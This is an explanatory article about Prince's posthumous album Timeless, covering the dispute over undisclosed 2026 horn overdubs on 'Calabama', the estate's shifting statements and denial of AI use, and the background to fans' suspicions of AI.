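# Prince's album Timeless and the rumors that AI was used on it

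## What is Timeless, and who controls Prince's unreleased recordings?

*Timeless* is an album of ten recordings that the American musician Prince made between 1977 and 2016 but never released. His estate released it on August 28, 2026. Some fans suspected that its producers had used artificial intelligence, especially on the funk song "Calabama". The estate denied this but admitted that "Calabama" contained horn parts from 2026. Judging the dispute requires knowing who runs Prince's archive, what they chose to release, and what engineers ordinarily do to old tapes.

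Prince Rogers Nelson came from Minneapolis and became one of the biggest pop stars of the 1980s, above all with the 1984 film and album *Purple Rain*. He wrote and produced his own records and often played every instrument on them. In *Prince is 'Timeless.' His new album could have used more time*, the music writer Andrea Swensson (2026) counts 39 albums released in his lifetime. He was fiercely protective of his work and fought a long public battle with his label, Warner Bros. Records, over the rights to his recordings. He also sued Facebook users who had posted links to unauthorized music, according to KQED's *Prince's 1999 Is Remastered, Reissued and Packed With 35 New Songs*.

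### The Vault

Prince kept his unreleased recordings in the Vault, his archive of tapes and film at Paisley Park, the studio complex in Chanhassen, Minnesota, where he lived and worked. In a 2014 interview quoted in Mic's *Prince's Unreleased Music Might Be Some of His Best*, he said that there were really several vaults and that he had not always given record companies his best songs.

According to the Star Tribune's *From unheard songs to cat doodles*, Prince had apparently forgotten the combination to the Vault's locked door in the basement and had piled boxes of tapes in the room outside. The administrators of his estate had the storage company Iron Mountain barcode the collection and truck it to Hollywood. Bricker (2017), who catalogued the collection for the company, told the court in *Declaration of Eric Bricker* that most of it had been sitting in what looked like office space. Michael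 Howe, who became the Vault's archivist in 2017, then began to list and digitize it. He said in I Like Your Old Stuff's *Interview Prince Archivist Michael Howe on Prince Vault* that the Vault held far more unreleased than released music.

That work is still unfinished. Jon Bream reported in the Minnesota Star Tribune in April 2026 (*We want more from Prince's vault. Here's why we can't have it*) that 55% of the Vault remained undocumented and that the estate had hired a new group of archivists and engineers in January. Bream does not say whether the 55% refers to tapes, hours of sound, or objects. In any case, the people who chose the songs for *Timeless* did not have a full list of what Prince left.

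### How control passed to the present managers

Prince died on April 21, 2016, without a will, a spouse or children, and his six siblings inherited equal shares of his estate. Six days later, a Minnesota court appointed a bank, Bremer Trust, as temporary administrator (Comerica, *Memorandum Regarding Application of Existing Orders and Protocols to the Personal Representative*). Another bank, Comerica, took over on February 1, 2017, under the Carver County District Court's *Order for Amended Letters* (2017).

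The heirs soon fell out with Comerica. One of their allies was L. Londell McMillan, a New York entertainment lawyer who had got Prince out of his Warner Bros. contract in the 1990s. The three eldest siblings asked the court to remove the bank. McMillan supported them in *Declaration of L. Londell McMillan* (2017), swearing that he had seen at first hand the bank's "lack of knowledge and expertise" in music matters. Comerica stayed, and the heirs split. Three sold to Primary Wave, a New York company that buys the rights to famous songs. The other three kept their half and gave part of it to McMillan and to Charles F. Spicer Jr., a musician and producer who had known Prince as a teenager.

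Published accounts disagree about when the management changed. Bream gives 2021, while the critic Stephen Thomas Erlewine (2026), in *Prince's Vault may not be "Timeless"*, gives 2022. The confusion comes from treating ownership and management as one event. Primary Wave completed its main purchases in the summer of 2021, and the Star Tribune's *Big music firm controls half of Prince's estate as case winds down* (2021) described the estate that July as already under the control of the company and the three eldest siblings. But Comerica was still the administrator, and it was still arguing with the tax authorities over what the estate was worth. (They eventually settled on $156.4 million, according to KAAL's *Court approves deal to distribute assets, close Prince's estate*.)

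The handover came a year later, in 2022, which is the relevant date for who is responsible for a release. Prince Legacy LLC, which holds the three eldest siblings' half, has an operating agreement from July 25, 2022. According to the Carver County District Court's *Notice of Filing of Order* (2022), the court filed its order distributing the assets on August 1. The probate case ended that month. McMillan told Bream in April 2026 that he and his partners had taken control three and a half years earlier, which also points to 2022.

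Since then, Prince Legacy and a holding company owned by Primary Wave have each owned about half of the estate. Each received half of the companies that Prince left, including his record label, his publishing company and Paisley Park. They manage the estate jointly, though McMillan makes most of the public statements. He told Bream that they also have to reach agreements with Warner, Sony and Universal Music Publishing.

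His position is very secure. In *Memorandum Opinion*, the Delaware judge McCormick (2024) explains that McMillan and Spicer each own 10% of Prince Legacy, or about 5% of the estate. Yet the operating agreement gives them day-to-day control of the company. The other members can remove one of them only if he fails to do the job and the other manager consents. Prince's sister Sharon Nelson came to regret signing this agreement. In December 2023, she and several relatives, who together made up most of the company's family owners, tried to rewrite it and put themselves in charge. McCormick ruled in July 2024 that the agreement did not allow this.

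### The album

*Timeless* was the first collection of Vault recordings since the 2023 *Diamonds and Pearls* box set, and the first that McMillan and Spicer led themselves. The official announcement, Shore Fire Media's *Prince Estate Announces Timeless* (2026), called it the first Prince release "curated to span every major era of his career". The years in the table come from the estate. Most of the background comes from *Timeless* on Goldies Parade, a long-running fan site, and its session details deserve some caution.

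| Track | Year | Background |
|---|---|---|
| I Am You | 1977 | Studio recording from Minneapolis, before Prince's first album |
| Tick Tick Bang | 1981 | Early version, meant for the group Vanity 6; Prince remade the song for *Graffiti Bridge* (1990) |
| Heaven | 1985 | Once a candidate for an abandoned stage musical |
| I Wonder | 1989 | Actually a 1991 reworking, according to Goldies Parade |
| With This Tear | 1991 | Prince's own version of a ballad that he gave to Celine Dion |
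| Stone | 1995 | A song by Sandra St. Victor and others, which Prince rearranged |
| Calabama | 2003 | Opening track of an early version of *Musicology*; new horns in 2026 |
| The Guilty Ones | 2007 | Reportedly a complaint about drunk concertgoers in London |
| Bestest Friend | 2012 | Contains a sample of Emeli Sandé's "Maybe" |
| How Come You Don't Call Me Anymore? (Live) | 2016 | From a solo piano concert in Oakland, seven weeks before Prince's death |

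Chris James, an engineer for Prince in the musician's last years, mixed and mastered the album. He had also recorded "Bestest Friend" at Paisley Park in 2012. Hayden Merrick's *Prince's estate compiles unreleased recordings on Timeless* (2026) lists McMillan, Spicer and James as the producers. The Second Disc's *This is Not a Review of Prince's 'Timeless.' Here's Why* (2026) notes that all ten tracks have new mixes, meaning that the instruments and voices were rebalanced. The estate's announcement in June mentioned neither James nor the remixing.

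Two songs came out before the album. "With This Tear" was released in April to mark ten years since Prince's death, and "Stone" followed with the album's announcement on June 4. Shore Fire Media dated "With This Tear" to April 2, but Goldies Parade's date of April 20 is much more plausible because it is the eve of the anniversary. The two sources also disagree about who plays on the song. Shore Fire Media wrote that Prince performed every instrument, while Goldies Parade lists a drummer, a bassist and an orchestral arranger. This disagreement has nothing to do with AI, but it suggests that the estate's publicity is a poor guide to who played what.

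### A short album in place of a large box

At 41 minutes, *Timeless* is much smaller than earlier releases from the Vault. The 2019 reissue of *1999* had 35 previously unreleased tracks. The *Sign o' the Times* set had three discs of them plus a full concert, and cost around two hundred dollars. Goldies Parade reports that the estate considered as many as seventy songs for *Timeless* and at one point a double album.

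McMillan explained the change to Brian Hiatt of Rolling Stone, in an interview that Erlewine quotes at length. He said that young people do not buy big boxes of unreleased music, and that ten songs from across a career make a better introduction than a 60-song set at $125. Many buyers of the earlier boxes, he added, had told him they never opened them. He also argued that the estate should pick songs that survive in formats it can mix and master for current listening, because "a great song can get lost in an outdated production of a generation". When Hiatt asked about remixes with new production, McMillan was vague, but he said that the music had to reach young people "in the sonics that they appreciate" or they would stop listening after two bars.

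Erlewine disagrees. The earlier sets are all on streaming services, so a curious teenager can hear them without paying $125, and he thinks the brittle 1980s sound is a good part of their appeal. Some evidence supports him. Bream reports that after the series *Stranger Things* used "Purple Rain" and "When Doves Cry" in its December 2025 finale, Spotify streams of the songs among Gen Z listeners rose by 577% and 128%, respectively. The songs drew those listeners without being modernized, but they are two of the most famous songs of their decade and had a hit show behind them. An obscure outtake might well need more help.

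Sales also gave McMillan's theory little support. *Timeless* peaked at number 59 in the United States and 62 in Britain, and according to Goldies Parade, every earlier deluxe edition sold more in its first week. But devoted fans buy early, so first-week figures are a weak test of an album meant for people who do not know Prince yet.

The reviews ranged from mixed to poor. Swensson, writing for the Minnesota public radio station The Current on the day of release, liked much of the music and admired James's mixing, but she found the selection erratic and missed the essays, interviews and photographs that usually come with such albums. She also noticed how finished "Calabama" and the next two songs sounded, which she attributed to James or perhaps to uncredited overdubs that Prince had added later.

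Four days later Erlewine gave the album two stars and called it "an overdubbed, dispiriting mess". By then the trombonist Greg Boyer had revealed that he recorded his part on "Calabama" that same year, and Erlewine wrote that he could no longer listen to the other tracks without suspecting additions. The Second Disc, a website about reissues, dropped its planned review for the same reason and said it did not expect to cover further Prince releases under the current leadership unless they met a standard of honesty. Goldies Parade was the exception, giving the album four stars out of five and warmly praising the choice of songs. The news about the horns clearly made the later verdicts harsher, but Swensson had complained about the album's length and presentation before the news came out.

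### From tape to finished record

"With This Tear" is an example of how a record comes together. According to Goldies Parade, Prince recorded the song in November 1991 with a piano and a guide vocal, a temporary vocal for another singer to learn from. The arranger Clare Fischer added an orchestral part in January 1992.

A multitrack recording keeps each of these on its own track, in time with the others. An engineer can turn down or silence the piano without changing the voice. The orchestra is an overdub, a part that musicians record later to fit what is already there. Overdubbing is routine, and it let Prince play all the parts of a band himself. The "Calabama" horns are different because they were added after Prince died, so he could not approve or reject them.

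To make a mix, the engineer decides how loud each track should be, where it sits between the left and right speakers, and how much echo or filtering it gets, and then combines everything into one stereo recording. After that the parts are no longer separate. The master comes last. Here the engineer adjusts the overall loudness and tone of the stereo recording so that it sits well beside the other songs on the album. (Record companies also use "masters" for the finished recordings they own and copy, and those were what Prince fought Warner Bros. over.)

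Mixing can change a song a great deal without adding a note. If Prince recorded a guitar in 1981 and left it out of his rough mix, an engineer in 2026 can bring it up, and a fan who knows only the rough mix will hear a guitar part that is new to them. This requires the multitrack. When only a stereo tape survived, engineers traditionally had to remaster it or leave it alone, but AI can now separate a stereo recording into parts that can be remixed.

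### Five meanings of "AI was used"

People who say a record "used AI" can mean any of five things, and a producer who denies it may have only one or two in mind.

When people hear that AI was used on an album, most probably think first of generated instruments. A generative model learns patterns from a huge number of recordings, then produces new sound, either from a written request or to fit a track the user supplies. On "With This Tear," this would mean that no musicians played the orchestral part. Boyer and two other musicians played the new horns on "Calabama," so those were not generated.

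Imitating a singer's voice is more troubling when the singer is dead. Usually another person sings the line, and a model trained on the star's recordings makes it sound like the star while keeping the tune, timing and words. If this were done with Prince's voice, listeners would hear him sing something he never sang. A producer could use the method for a whole song or to repair one mumbled word, and a repair that short would be very hard to notice.

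Source separation software splits a finished recording into voices, drums and other instruments. It is trained on many songs to recognize what each typically sounds like in a mix, and it estimates how much of the sound at each moment belongs to each. The separated tracks are a rough substitute for a lost multitrack recording. They are still Prince's own performance, apart from errors such as a watery cymbal or a trace of piano behind the voice. An engineer can use them to rebalance a song that survives only in stereo, or to add new parts to it.

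Noise removal and restoration are much older than AI. Engineers have long filtered out hiss, hum and clicks, and newer software is better at separating them from the music. Some tools also fill in what a worn tape has lost, such as the highest frequencies. The software has to estimate this missing sound, so the line between restoring and generating sound is not always clear.

Automatic mixing or mastering changes a recording the least. The software measures a track, compares it with other records, and picks settings for loudness and tone that an engineer would otherwise choose by ear. It doesn't add notes or imitate anyone, though it can make a 1981 demo sound oddly like a record from this year.

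## What did the estate say about "Calabama" and AI, and how did its account change?

Prince recorded "Calabama" at Paisley Park on January 21, 2003. *Prince's 'Calabama' EP Reveals Original Recording Without Added Horns* (Jack, 2026) gives the credits that the estate later published: Prince composed, arranged, produced and performed the song, John Blackwell played drums, and Joe Lipinski was the recording engineer. The song is a rap that warns musicians against recording contracts. Concertgoers knew part of it as "Prince and the Band," which Prince performed occasionally until 2012, according to Goldies Parade. In August 2006 he turned that part into a separate song and recorded it twice within days, once alone and once with a full band. He released none of these recordings, but a version of "Calabama" leaked to fans.

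In the bridge of "Calabama," Prince calls out "horns" twice. On the leaked version a synthesizer part comes next, while *Timeless* has a real horn section, according to MusicRadar's *We understand not everyone will agree on every decision made regarding Prince*. The new horns are a small change to a ten-song album, but they became a scandal because the estate had presented the song as a 2003 recording and one of its managers then told a roomful of fans that nobody had added anything.

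The first of these was only an omission. Shore Fire's press release of June 4, *Prince estate announces new collection of rare and unreleased vault recordings*, gives a single year for each song and lists this one as "Calabama - 2003." That gave readers no reason to think a musician had played on the song in 2026.

### The release party

The estate launched the album on August 28 with a party at Paisley Park. Charles F. Spicer Jr., who runs Prince Legacy with McMillan, was asked whether anything on *Timeless* had been "changed, edited, completed, or remixed." He answered that "contrary to what people may be saying," all the recordings came from the formats on which Prince had made them. He added, "Nothing was added, nothing was edited."

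*Prince Timeless Controversy Over Timeless* (Cashmere, 2026), an article for the music news site Noise11, adds that McMillan was present and that Spicer's answer included a denial that the producers had used AI. Cashmere paraphrases this denial, so Spicer's exact words are not on record, and neither is whether someone in the audience asked about AI or Spicer brought it up. The quotation in MusicRadar's report does not mention AI. If Cashmere is right, the estate first denied using AI in the same answer in which it denied adding anything, and the denial about additions lasted four days.

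Spicer's remark about "what people may be saying" also shows that he knew of doubts about the album on the day it came out.

Besides the problem with the horns, Spicer's answer was misleading about remixing, which the questioner had also asked about. The sleeve disclosed Chris James's new mixes, as Duquette (2026) points out in *Controversy Erupts Over Undisclosed Overdubs on New Prince Album*. Anyone who had bought the CD that day could read this. Spicer may have meant only that James had worked from the original tapes, but a fan who asks whether a recording has been remixed will take "nothing was edited" as a no.

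### How fans spotted the horns

The sleeve notes list little more than each song's recording date and musicians. For "Calabama," they list Greg Boyer on trombone, Adrian Crutchfield on saxophone and Lynn Grissett on trumpet. Boyer's credit raised no suspicion because he was playing with Prince around 2003. But Crutchfield and Grissett first appeared on stage with Prince in 2012, nine years after the song's printed recording date, and fans did not believe that either had worked with him earlier.

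The credits alone did not prove that anyone had worked on the song after Prince's death. Prince often returned to old recordings, as he had with "I Wonder," and he could have brought in the two players himself at any time from 2012 until he died.

Boyer ruled that out on Facebook. He told a fan that the part was "recorded a couple of months ago in my basement studio," and confirmed that the song had no brass before then.

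He said only that the session took place "several months ago," according to The Second Disc, and Goldies Parade puts it in early 2026. But Goldies Parade's understanding is also that *Timeless* was not an active project when "With This Tear" came out on April 20, so a session for the album more likely took place in late spring or early summer. If it was in the summer, the horns had not yet been recorded when the estate announced the album, and the "2003" in the press release was correct when Shore Fire sent it out.

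It is also unclear who was in the basement. MusicRadar takes Boyer to mean that all the horn parts were recorded there, while Stereogum's *Prince's Label Clarifies Controversial "Calabama" Credits* (2026) mentions only his own. Horn players often record separately and send in their files, so Boyer may have been there alone.

### Spicer's correction

Spicer responded on X on Tuesday, September 1. (The post Duquette links to was published at 12:35 p.m. Minneapolis time, according to the timestamp encoded in its address.) He wrote that he had earlier stated that nothing had been edited or added to "Calabama," that he had "since confirmed" the additional horns, and that he took responsibility for the inaccurate statement.

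Spicer's correction on X was prompt and fairly direct, but narrower than his original remarks. He had talked about "all these recordings" at the party, but on X he described his mistake as one about "Calabama," which left fans wondering about the other nine songs for two more days.

He did not explain how the mistake had happened either. "Since confirmed" implies that he had not known about the horns on August 28. That is a little hard to accept, because he was one of the album's three producers and the song's sleeve credits name the players. It is harder still because ArtistDirect's *Prince Estate Faces Backlash Over Undisclosed Horn Overdubs on New Album "Timeless"* (2026) reports that Crutchfield said James and Spicer had both contacted him recently.

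ArtistDirect's article needs some caution because it reads like a summary of another outlet's reporting and contradicts itself at one point. According to the article, Crutchfield had not listened to the album yet and was not sure whether his saxophone was on "Calabama." Since the musician himself was unsure whether James had used his part, Spicer, a manager, could have been unsure too. Spicer was careless at the very least, since he could have read the sleeve before answering, but the evidence does not show that he lied.

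In the rest of his post, Spicer defended the horns. He wrote that the players had worked with Prince, "which makes their contribution especially meaningful." He said that future releases would sometimes include alternate versions and arrangements, and that any changes should be "intentional, clearly understood, and approved," though he did not say who would approve them.

Goldies Parade also says the estate admitted on September 1 that it had wanted to polish the album for a younger audience. That reason does not appear in the passages Duquette quotes from Spicer's post. It resembles McMillan's earlier comments to Rolling Stone about young people and "sonics," and Goldies Parade may have confused the two statements.

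### When the longer statement came out

The estate posted its full account on Instagram later that week, under the names of NPG Records and "The Prince Management Team." NPG is Prince's old label, so this reply was more official than Spicer's.

The estate's Instagram post went up at 10:36 p.m. on Thursday, September 3, Minneapolis time. Instagram encodes the time in a post's address, and *Prince's Estate Responds to Rumors That AI Was Used* (Galiher, 2026) links to the post. Stereogum had printed the text by 9:43 a.m. on Friday, New York time. ArtistDirect dates the post to September 3, while Cashmere and Goldies Parade give September 4. When the post went up, it was already Friday in Britain, where Goldies Parade is based, and in Australia, where Noise11 is.

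### The statement, claim by claim

The estate wrote that Prince's voice calls for horns twice and that the archived multitrack has a synthesizer "filling that space." This is well supported. The leaked version, which fans had before the estate had any reason to defend itself, also has the synthesizer. Boyer's remark that there was no brass on the track is also consistent with this.

The estate called the bridge "the unfinished portion" of the song and the new part "the intended horn line." Cashmere's summary is that Prince had put in the synthesizer temporarily. No document or witness from 2003 has emerged to support this. The estate inferred it from the word "horns," and Goldies Parade considers that a bad inference, because Prince also calls for horns in "Face Down" and synthesizers standing in for horns were a trademark of the Minneapolis sound.

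The estate named the same three musicians as the sleeve and wrote that they had "close ties to Prince." All three did play in his bands, and Boyer has publicly confirmed his own part. The main evidence for who played saxophone and trumpet is the printed credits, along with Crutchfield's report that James and Spicer had been in touch. There is no particular reason to doubt the credits.

The estate did not say who had the idea, although one person had taken responsibility two days earlier. It wrote that the horn players "were assembled" and closed by saying that "no one or two individuals are responsible for the business of Prince."

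"All of Prince's original recorded parts remain intact" could mean that the multitrack in the Vault is undamaged or that everything Prince played is still audible on *Timeless*. The first is almost certainly true, since an engineer who adds horns works on a copy and does not need to erase anything. The second depends on what James did with the synthesizer in the bridge. Goldies Parade describes the horns as layered over it, while Cashmere writes that they replaced it. The estate's word "overdub" fits either account, because an engineer can add a part and then mute the one beneath it, which would leave Prince's part intact in the archive but missing from the record.

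The estate correctly pointed out that the packaging credited all three players, "despite some claims to the contrary." This counts against a cover-up, because people trying to hide a new horn section would not print the players' names on the sleeve. But the only recording date the notes gave beside those names was 2003. A buyer who did not know when Crutchfield and Grissett joined Prince would have concluded that they played on the song that January.

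Apart from "Calabama," the estate wrote, "no overdubs were used on any other recording for Timeless, posthumously." Of the estate's claims, this one matters most for the rest of the album and has the least outside support. ArtistDirect reports that the trombonist Michael B. Nelson confirmed playing on "Bestest Friend" in 2012, when Prince was alive, but that accounts only for the trombone on one song.

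The same article, however, reports that James enlisted Crutchfield and Nelson to add overdubs to "older tracks," and that Nelson declined to record anything new. If James did ask for parts on several songs, the plan for the album may once have included more new recording than one bridge. But Nelson plays the trombone, so James may simply have asked him first for the part that Boyer ended up playing.

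The claim is also narrower than it may sound. The estate ruled out new overdubs but did not rule out cuts, repairs or tempo changes, and it could not have ruled out remixing.

The estate wrote that it planned "to provide even more details" about its releases. It did not say which details, or whether future sleeve notes would date every added part, the only information "Calabama" had needed. It also made clear that it would keep releasing unfinished recordings, writing that many recordings in the Vault are incomplete and that this "should not prevent them from being released."

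The estate thanked its supporters, acknowledged that some people objected, and asked fans to put their questions "with kindness and respect." The passages that Stereogum and MusicRadar printed contain no apology. MusicRadar reports that the estate ended by promising "more to come and soon."

### What the denial of AI covers

The estate gave AI one sentence: "Of course, no AI was used on any Prince music."

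Taken literally, this statement rules out all five things people can mean when they say a record used AI, for every Prince recording. The current managers cannot promise that much, because their predecessors released several large sets. The managers would have to ask each engineer who worked on those sets which software they used.

The estate probably meant "no AI" in a narrower sense, that no software generated an instrument or imitated Prince's voice, because the sentence comes right after others about who played the horns and whether other songs had overdubs. Boyer's account supports this for the trombone on "Calabama," and the named players make it very likely for the other two horns. Boyer's account doesn't cover Prince's singing or the other nine songs.

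Source separation, noise removal and automatic mixing are harder to classify. The estate named no tools, and an engineer who cleans a tape with software that relies on machine learning may not think of it as AI. Source separation would have been pointless on "Calabama" because the multitrack survives, so James could add horns without first splitting a finished recording into its parts. The surviving multitrack does not rule out AI in mixing and mastering, which is where fans suspected it, according to Galiher. James could vouch for the mixing, which a horn player could not, but the statement did not quote him.

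The estate has been consistent about AI, if Cashmere's account of the party is right, but it changed its account of the overdubs within a week. A skeptical fan might reply that this difference means little, because the estate would have stuck to its denial of overdubs too if a trombonist had not answered a question on Facebook.

### The petition and the boycott

Some fans wanted more than a correction. ArtistDirect reports that Kares Balogh, a fan from Hungary who was "appalled and heartbroken," started a Change.org petition asking McMillan and Spicer to resign. A supporter named Nichole compared the horns to "painting over the Mona Lisa." By September 7, the petition had a little over 250 signatures, very few for a star of Prince's size. It also had no legal force, and even Sharon Nelson and her relatives had failed to remove the two managers in court.

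ArtistDirect also quotes Donny English, a Baltimore lawyer and longtime critic of the managers, who called the album a "debacle." English had bought every Prince release since 1978 but refused to buy this one. His complaints beyond "Calabama" included the $26.5 million stage musical of *Purple Rain* in Minneapolis and the failure to release Ezra Edelman's Netflix documentary about Prince. Duquette also mentions the documentary, which Netflix shelved in 2025 after McMillan and Spicer objected to it. He adds that Prince's official social media accounts had been posting unsourced quotations from Prince. So these fans already distrusted the managers, and they could now cite the horns as a specific complaint.

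Crutchfield, who had been asked to play on the album, partly agreed with the fans. According to ArtistDirect, he said their frustration was justified, and that adding something new to a song is different from claiming the songs are untouched.

The Second Disc's refusal to cover future releases probably hurt the estate more than the petition did, because its readers are the people who buy reissues. Mike Duquette, who founded the site, also wrote the September 1 news report, so the two articles give one person's view. He objected that the estate had misdescribed the recording. He did not object to new mixes, which he called nothing new for Prince outtakes. He wrote that he had never doubted that Prince himself had put together the tracks on sets released before the present managers took over. Now he would have to wonder each time, even when the added musicians were people Prince might well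 have called in.

At least one of Duquette's readers disagreed with the boycott, commenting that the site should cover these releases in more depth because buyers need someone to tell them what has been changed. That seems right in practice, since his own reporting had brought the horns to a wide audience's attention.

### How an overdub story became an AI story

The first news reports barely mentioned AI. Duquette's September 1 article, with a headline about "undisclosed overdubs," does not mention it at all. Stereogum's September 4 headline was about credits. MusicRadar covered the denial of AI use in half a sentence near the end of its discussion of the statement.

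The emphasis changed the next day. Viply's *Prince-Nachlass weist KI-Vorwürfe um 'Timeless' zurück* (2026), a German celebrity news item whose headline means "Prince estate rejects AI accusations over 'Timeless'", reported that the estate had responded on Instagram after some fans suspected AI. Galiher's article for Vice followed on September 7 with a similar headline and reported that the estate had "dispelled" the rumors.

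The estate opened its statement by saying that it was responding to concerns about the "credits, timing and arrangement" of "Calabama," which were concerns about the horns. The statement was more than 300 words long, and its one sentence about AI was ten words.

Galiher's article quotes the statement at length but leaves out the one sentence that mentions AI, as well as Spicer's answer at the party and his correction. Someone who read only this article would think that fans had started a wild rumor and the estate had cleared it up. They would not learn that the estate had first told fans that nothing had been added, or that fans had been right to doubt it.

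Cashmere wrote on September 8 that the discussion was moving the other way, from rumors about AI to how far anyone should alter a dead artist's recordings. Both descriptions can be true. Fans seem to have suspected AI early, and Boyer's post then gave them a real alteration to argue about. The general press started with the alteration and then turned to AI, which made a better headline.

### The October EP

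According to Goldies Parade, it emerged about a week after the Instagram statement that the sleeve also had the wrong date for "I Wonder," which Prince had retitled "Eye Wonder" when he reworked it. This mistake was different because Prince had made those changes himself, but it showed that the estate could get a date wrong without having anything to hide. That makes an innocent explanation for the "Calabama" credits somewhat more believable, but it also makes the estate's assurances about the other songs less reliable, since they depend on the same records.

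Fans had meanwhile been asking to hear "Calabama" without the horns. On October 9, NPG Records released a four-track digital EP that let them do so:

| Track | Length | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Calabama | 3:31 | The *Timeless* version, with the 2026 horns |
| Calabama (Vault Raw) | 3:28 | The 2003 recording without them |
| Prince and the Band (Vault Raw 1) | 4:28 | Prince alone, 2006 |
| Prince and the Band (Vault Raw 2) | 7:11 | Prince with a full band, August 22, 2006 |

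In the announcement, the estate acknowledged that listeners wanted to hear the song without the later horns, and it repeated that no other song on *Timeless* had received additional music after Prince's death. Goldies Parade broadens this to a promise that no other song had undergone "posthumous modification." That cannot be literally true, because James remixed them all.

The EP provided some of the detail that the estate had promised in September. Jack's article names the engineer for three of the EP's tracks and lists every player on the full-band recording. One of them is Boyer, who therefore played trombone on a song derived from "Calabama" twenty years before he recorded in his basement.

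Jack credits Ian Boxill with both recording and mixing the two versions of "Prince and the Band," so those are apparently mixes from the time. For "Calabama (Vault Raw)," Jack credits Lipinski with the recording but does not name a mixer, so it could be a mix that Prince heard in 2003 or a new one that an engineer made from the multitrack by leaving out the horns. Either would let a listener hear the synthesizer in the bridge, but only a mix from 2003 would show how Prince had left the song.

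## Why did fans suspect AI?

Every report of the AI rumor is secondhand. Galiher and Viply both write that fans suspected AI. So does Interia Muzyka's *W pośmiertnym albumie Prince'a fani doszukali się użycia AI. Twórcy odpierają zarzuty*, a Polish article whose headline means roughly "Fans detect AI on Prince's posthumous album, its makers reject the charge." None of them quotes a fan who suspected AI or links to a post by one, and no original post has turned up elsewhere. A good deal of fan discussion about other complaints survives, and it gives some idea of how common the suspicion was.

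### What fans complained about

Fans first had a chance to suspect AI in April, with the single "With This Tear." *1991 Prince demo for Céline Dion to be released Tuesday* (bozojones, 2026), a thread posted on the fan forum prince.org shortly after midnight on April 20, reported that the single was coming. None of the roughly twenty people who wrote the first 30 posts mentioned AI. They grumbled that the song had already leaked the year before and that a demo for Céline Dion was a strange way to mark the tenth anniversary of Prince's death.

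The song appeared on Spotify that evening. One poster wrote that it sounded much better than the leak but might have extra echo on Prince's voice. Another had already pointed out that the streaming service Tidal credited Chris James with the mixing and mastering. So one fan heard a possible change four months before the album and took it for an ordinary studio effect. Nobody in the thread mentioned AI, but that is weak evidence because most of the 30 posts were written before the official version came out.

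The complaints in August and September were similar. AARP's *New Prince Music Has His Gen X Fans Talking* describes a widely discussed Reddit post that called the songs "second-tier vault material," and replies from fans glad to hear anything new. Readers of The Second Disc disliked the random choice of songs and the cheap look of the CD. One of them later added more complaints, including a report that Sandra St. Victor disputed the credits on "Stone," the June single. Neither that reader nor the other commenters mentioned AI.

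Nobody has counted the people who suspected AI. The only protest with a reported number of participants was the petition against McMillan and Spicer, which, according to ArtistDirect, was about the horns. The suspicion was probably a minority view even among unhappy fans, though opinion on X and Facebook may have differed from opinion on the forums.

### When the rumor began

Cashmere reports that Spicer told people at the release party on August 28 that AI was not used on the album, before Boyer had explained the horns. This is the best evidence of an early rumor. If Cashmere is right, Boyer's post did not start the rumor.

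When *Timeless* came out, anyone who knew the leaked "Calabama" could hear brass where there had been a synthesizer. Until Boyer spoke up, fans could not tell whether Prince had added the brass in his last years, the estate had hired musicians, or a producer had generated it with AI. McMillan's remarks to Rolling Stone about adapting the music for young listeners would not have reassured them.

But Cashmere's paraphrase of that denial appeared on September 8, after headlines had begun to mention AI. They had started doing so shortly before Viply's September 5 article. Billboard's *Prince Estate Responds to Claims of Posthumous Polishing* (2026), published on September 4, already included "Of Course, No AI Was Used" in its headline, even though the claims it referred to were about polishing.

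Very few fans may therefore have accused anyone of using AI, and the estate's denial may have spread the idea further than they did. It is less likely that nobody had, because "of course" reads like a reply to someone and the estate was paying attention to its critics. In April, bozojones complained that the estate was busy arguing with fans on Twitter. Some fans probably did raise AI, as one complaint among many.

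### Horns or mixing?

The claim that fans suspected AI in the mixing and mastering comes from Galiher, who describes the rumor in three different ways. In the opening sentence, the rumor is that the estate used AI to complete the album. In the line under the headline, fans worry that one track "features AI." Galiher mentions "AI tools in its mixing and mastering" only further down, and only as a suspicion about "Calabama." These accusations are very different, since a producer could use automatic mastering on a song that Prince had finished, or put a generated horn part in a mix done entirely by hand.

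Interia Muzyka connects the accusation to the bridge of "Calabama," where Prince calls for horns. Viply reports only that fans had doubts about that song in particular.

The horns are a more convincing explanation than the mixing. James mixed and mastered all ten songs, so fans worried about AI mixing had no particular reason to single out "Calabama." They could compare it with a leaked version, but they could do the same with "With This Tear." "Calabama" stood out because it had a brass section that nobody could account for. Galiher may have seen the word "polishing" in other coverage and taken it to mean mixing and mastering, but that is a guess.

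The three articles may also share a single source. Viply and Interia Muzyka describe the album's contents in nearly the same words and in the same order, and Viply's photograph comes from BANG Media, a British celebrity news agency. Galiher writes for American readers but uses the British spelling "synthesiser" when quoting the estate. The estate presumably wrote "synthesizer," since MusicRadar, which is British, uses that spelling in the same quotation. If all three writers worked from one British agency story, the claim that fans suspected AI rests mostly on one unnamed reporter, who may have seen the posts or may have inferred them from the denial.

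### Why AI seemed plausible

Fans had some reason to suspect AI. Services such as Suno can usually generate a complete song with vocals in a minute or two, and they can add parts to an existing recording. A producer in 2026 could have given one of them the bridge of "Calabama" and asked for a funk horn section, for almost no money and without hiring musicians.

Well-known musicians were using AI tools openly. The producer Timbaland introduced an AI-generated "artist" called TaTa in June 2025. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) discusses the project and cites a Gallup survey in which an estimated 99% of Americans had used a product with AI in it during the previous week, and nearly two-thirds of users had not realized it. Most of those products were everyday ones such as navigation and weather apps, but a listener who knows how often AI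 goes unnoticed has some reason to wonder whether it was used on a record.

AI imitations of singers' voices had been familiar since 2023, when an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve" with AI versions of Drake's and the Weeknd's voices. NCC News, a student newsroom at Syracuse University, compared the song to an older case in which a court found that an advertiser had violated Bette Midler's rights by using a singer who sounded like her.

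Fans of dead musicians had their own reasons to distrust posthumous releases. Michael Jackson's first full posthumous album, which Duquette mentions in his article for The Second Disc, led to a long dispute in 2010 over whether Jackson had sung several of the songs. Skeptics then suspected a human impersonator, but estates have since begun using AI themselves. In May 2026, the estate of the rapper Rich Homie Quan released a video for a posthumous song that used software to generate every image of him, including scenes with his children, according to AceShowbiz's *Rich Homie Quan’s AI Posthumous Video for Still Dead Sparks Debate* (2026).

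Rod Stewart had already shown an AI-generated likeness of Prince at a concert in Georgia on August 1, 2025. The AI-generated film showed the late Ozzy Osbourne posing for photos with other dead stars, and The Independent's *Relatives of deceased stars wade in* (2025) lists Prince among them. Many people found it tasteless. Prince's estate does not appear to have been involved, but anyone who saw the clip knew that someone was willing to use Prince's likeness this way.

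### How much AI music there is, and whether people can hear it

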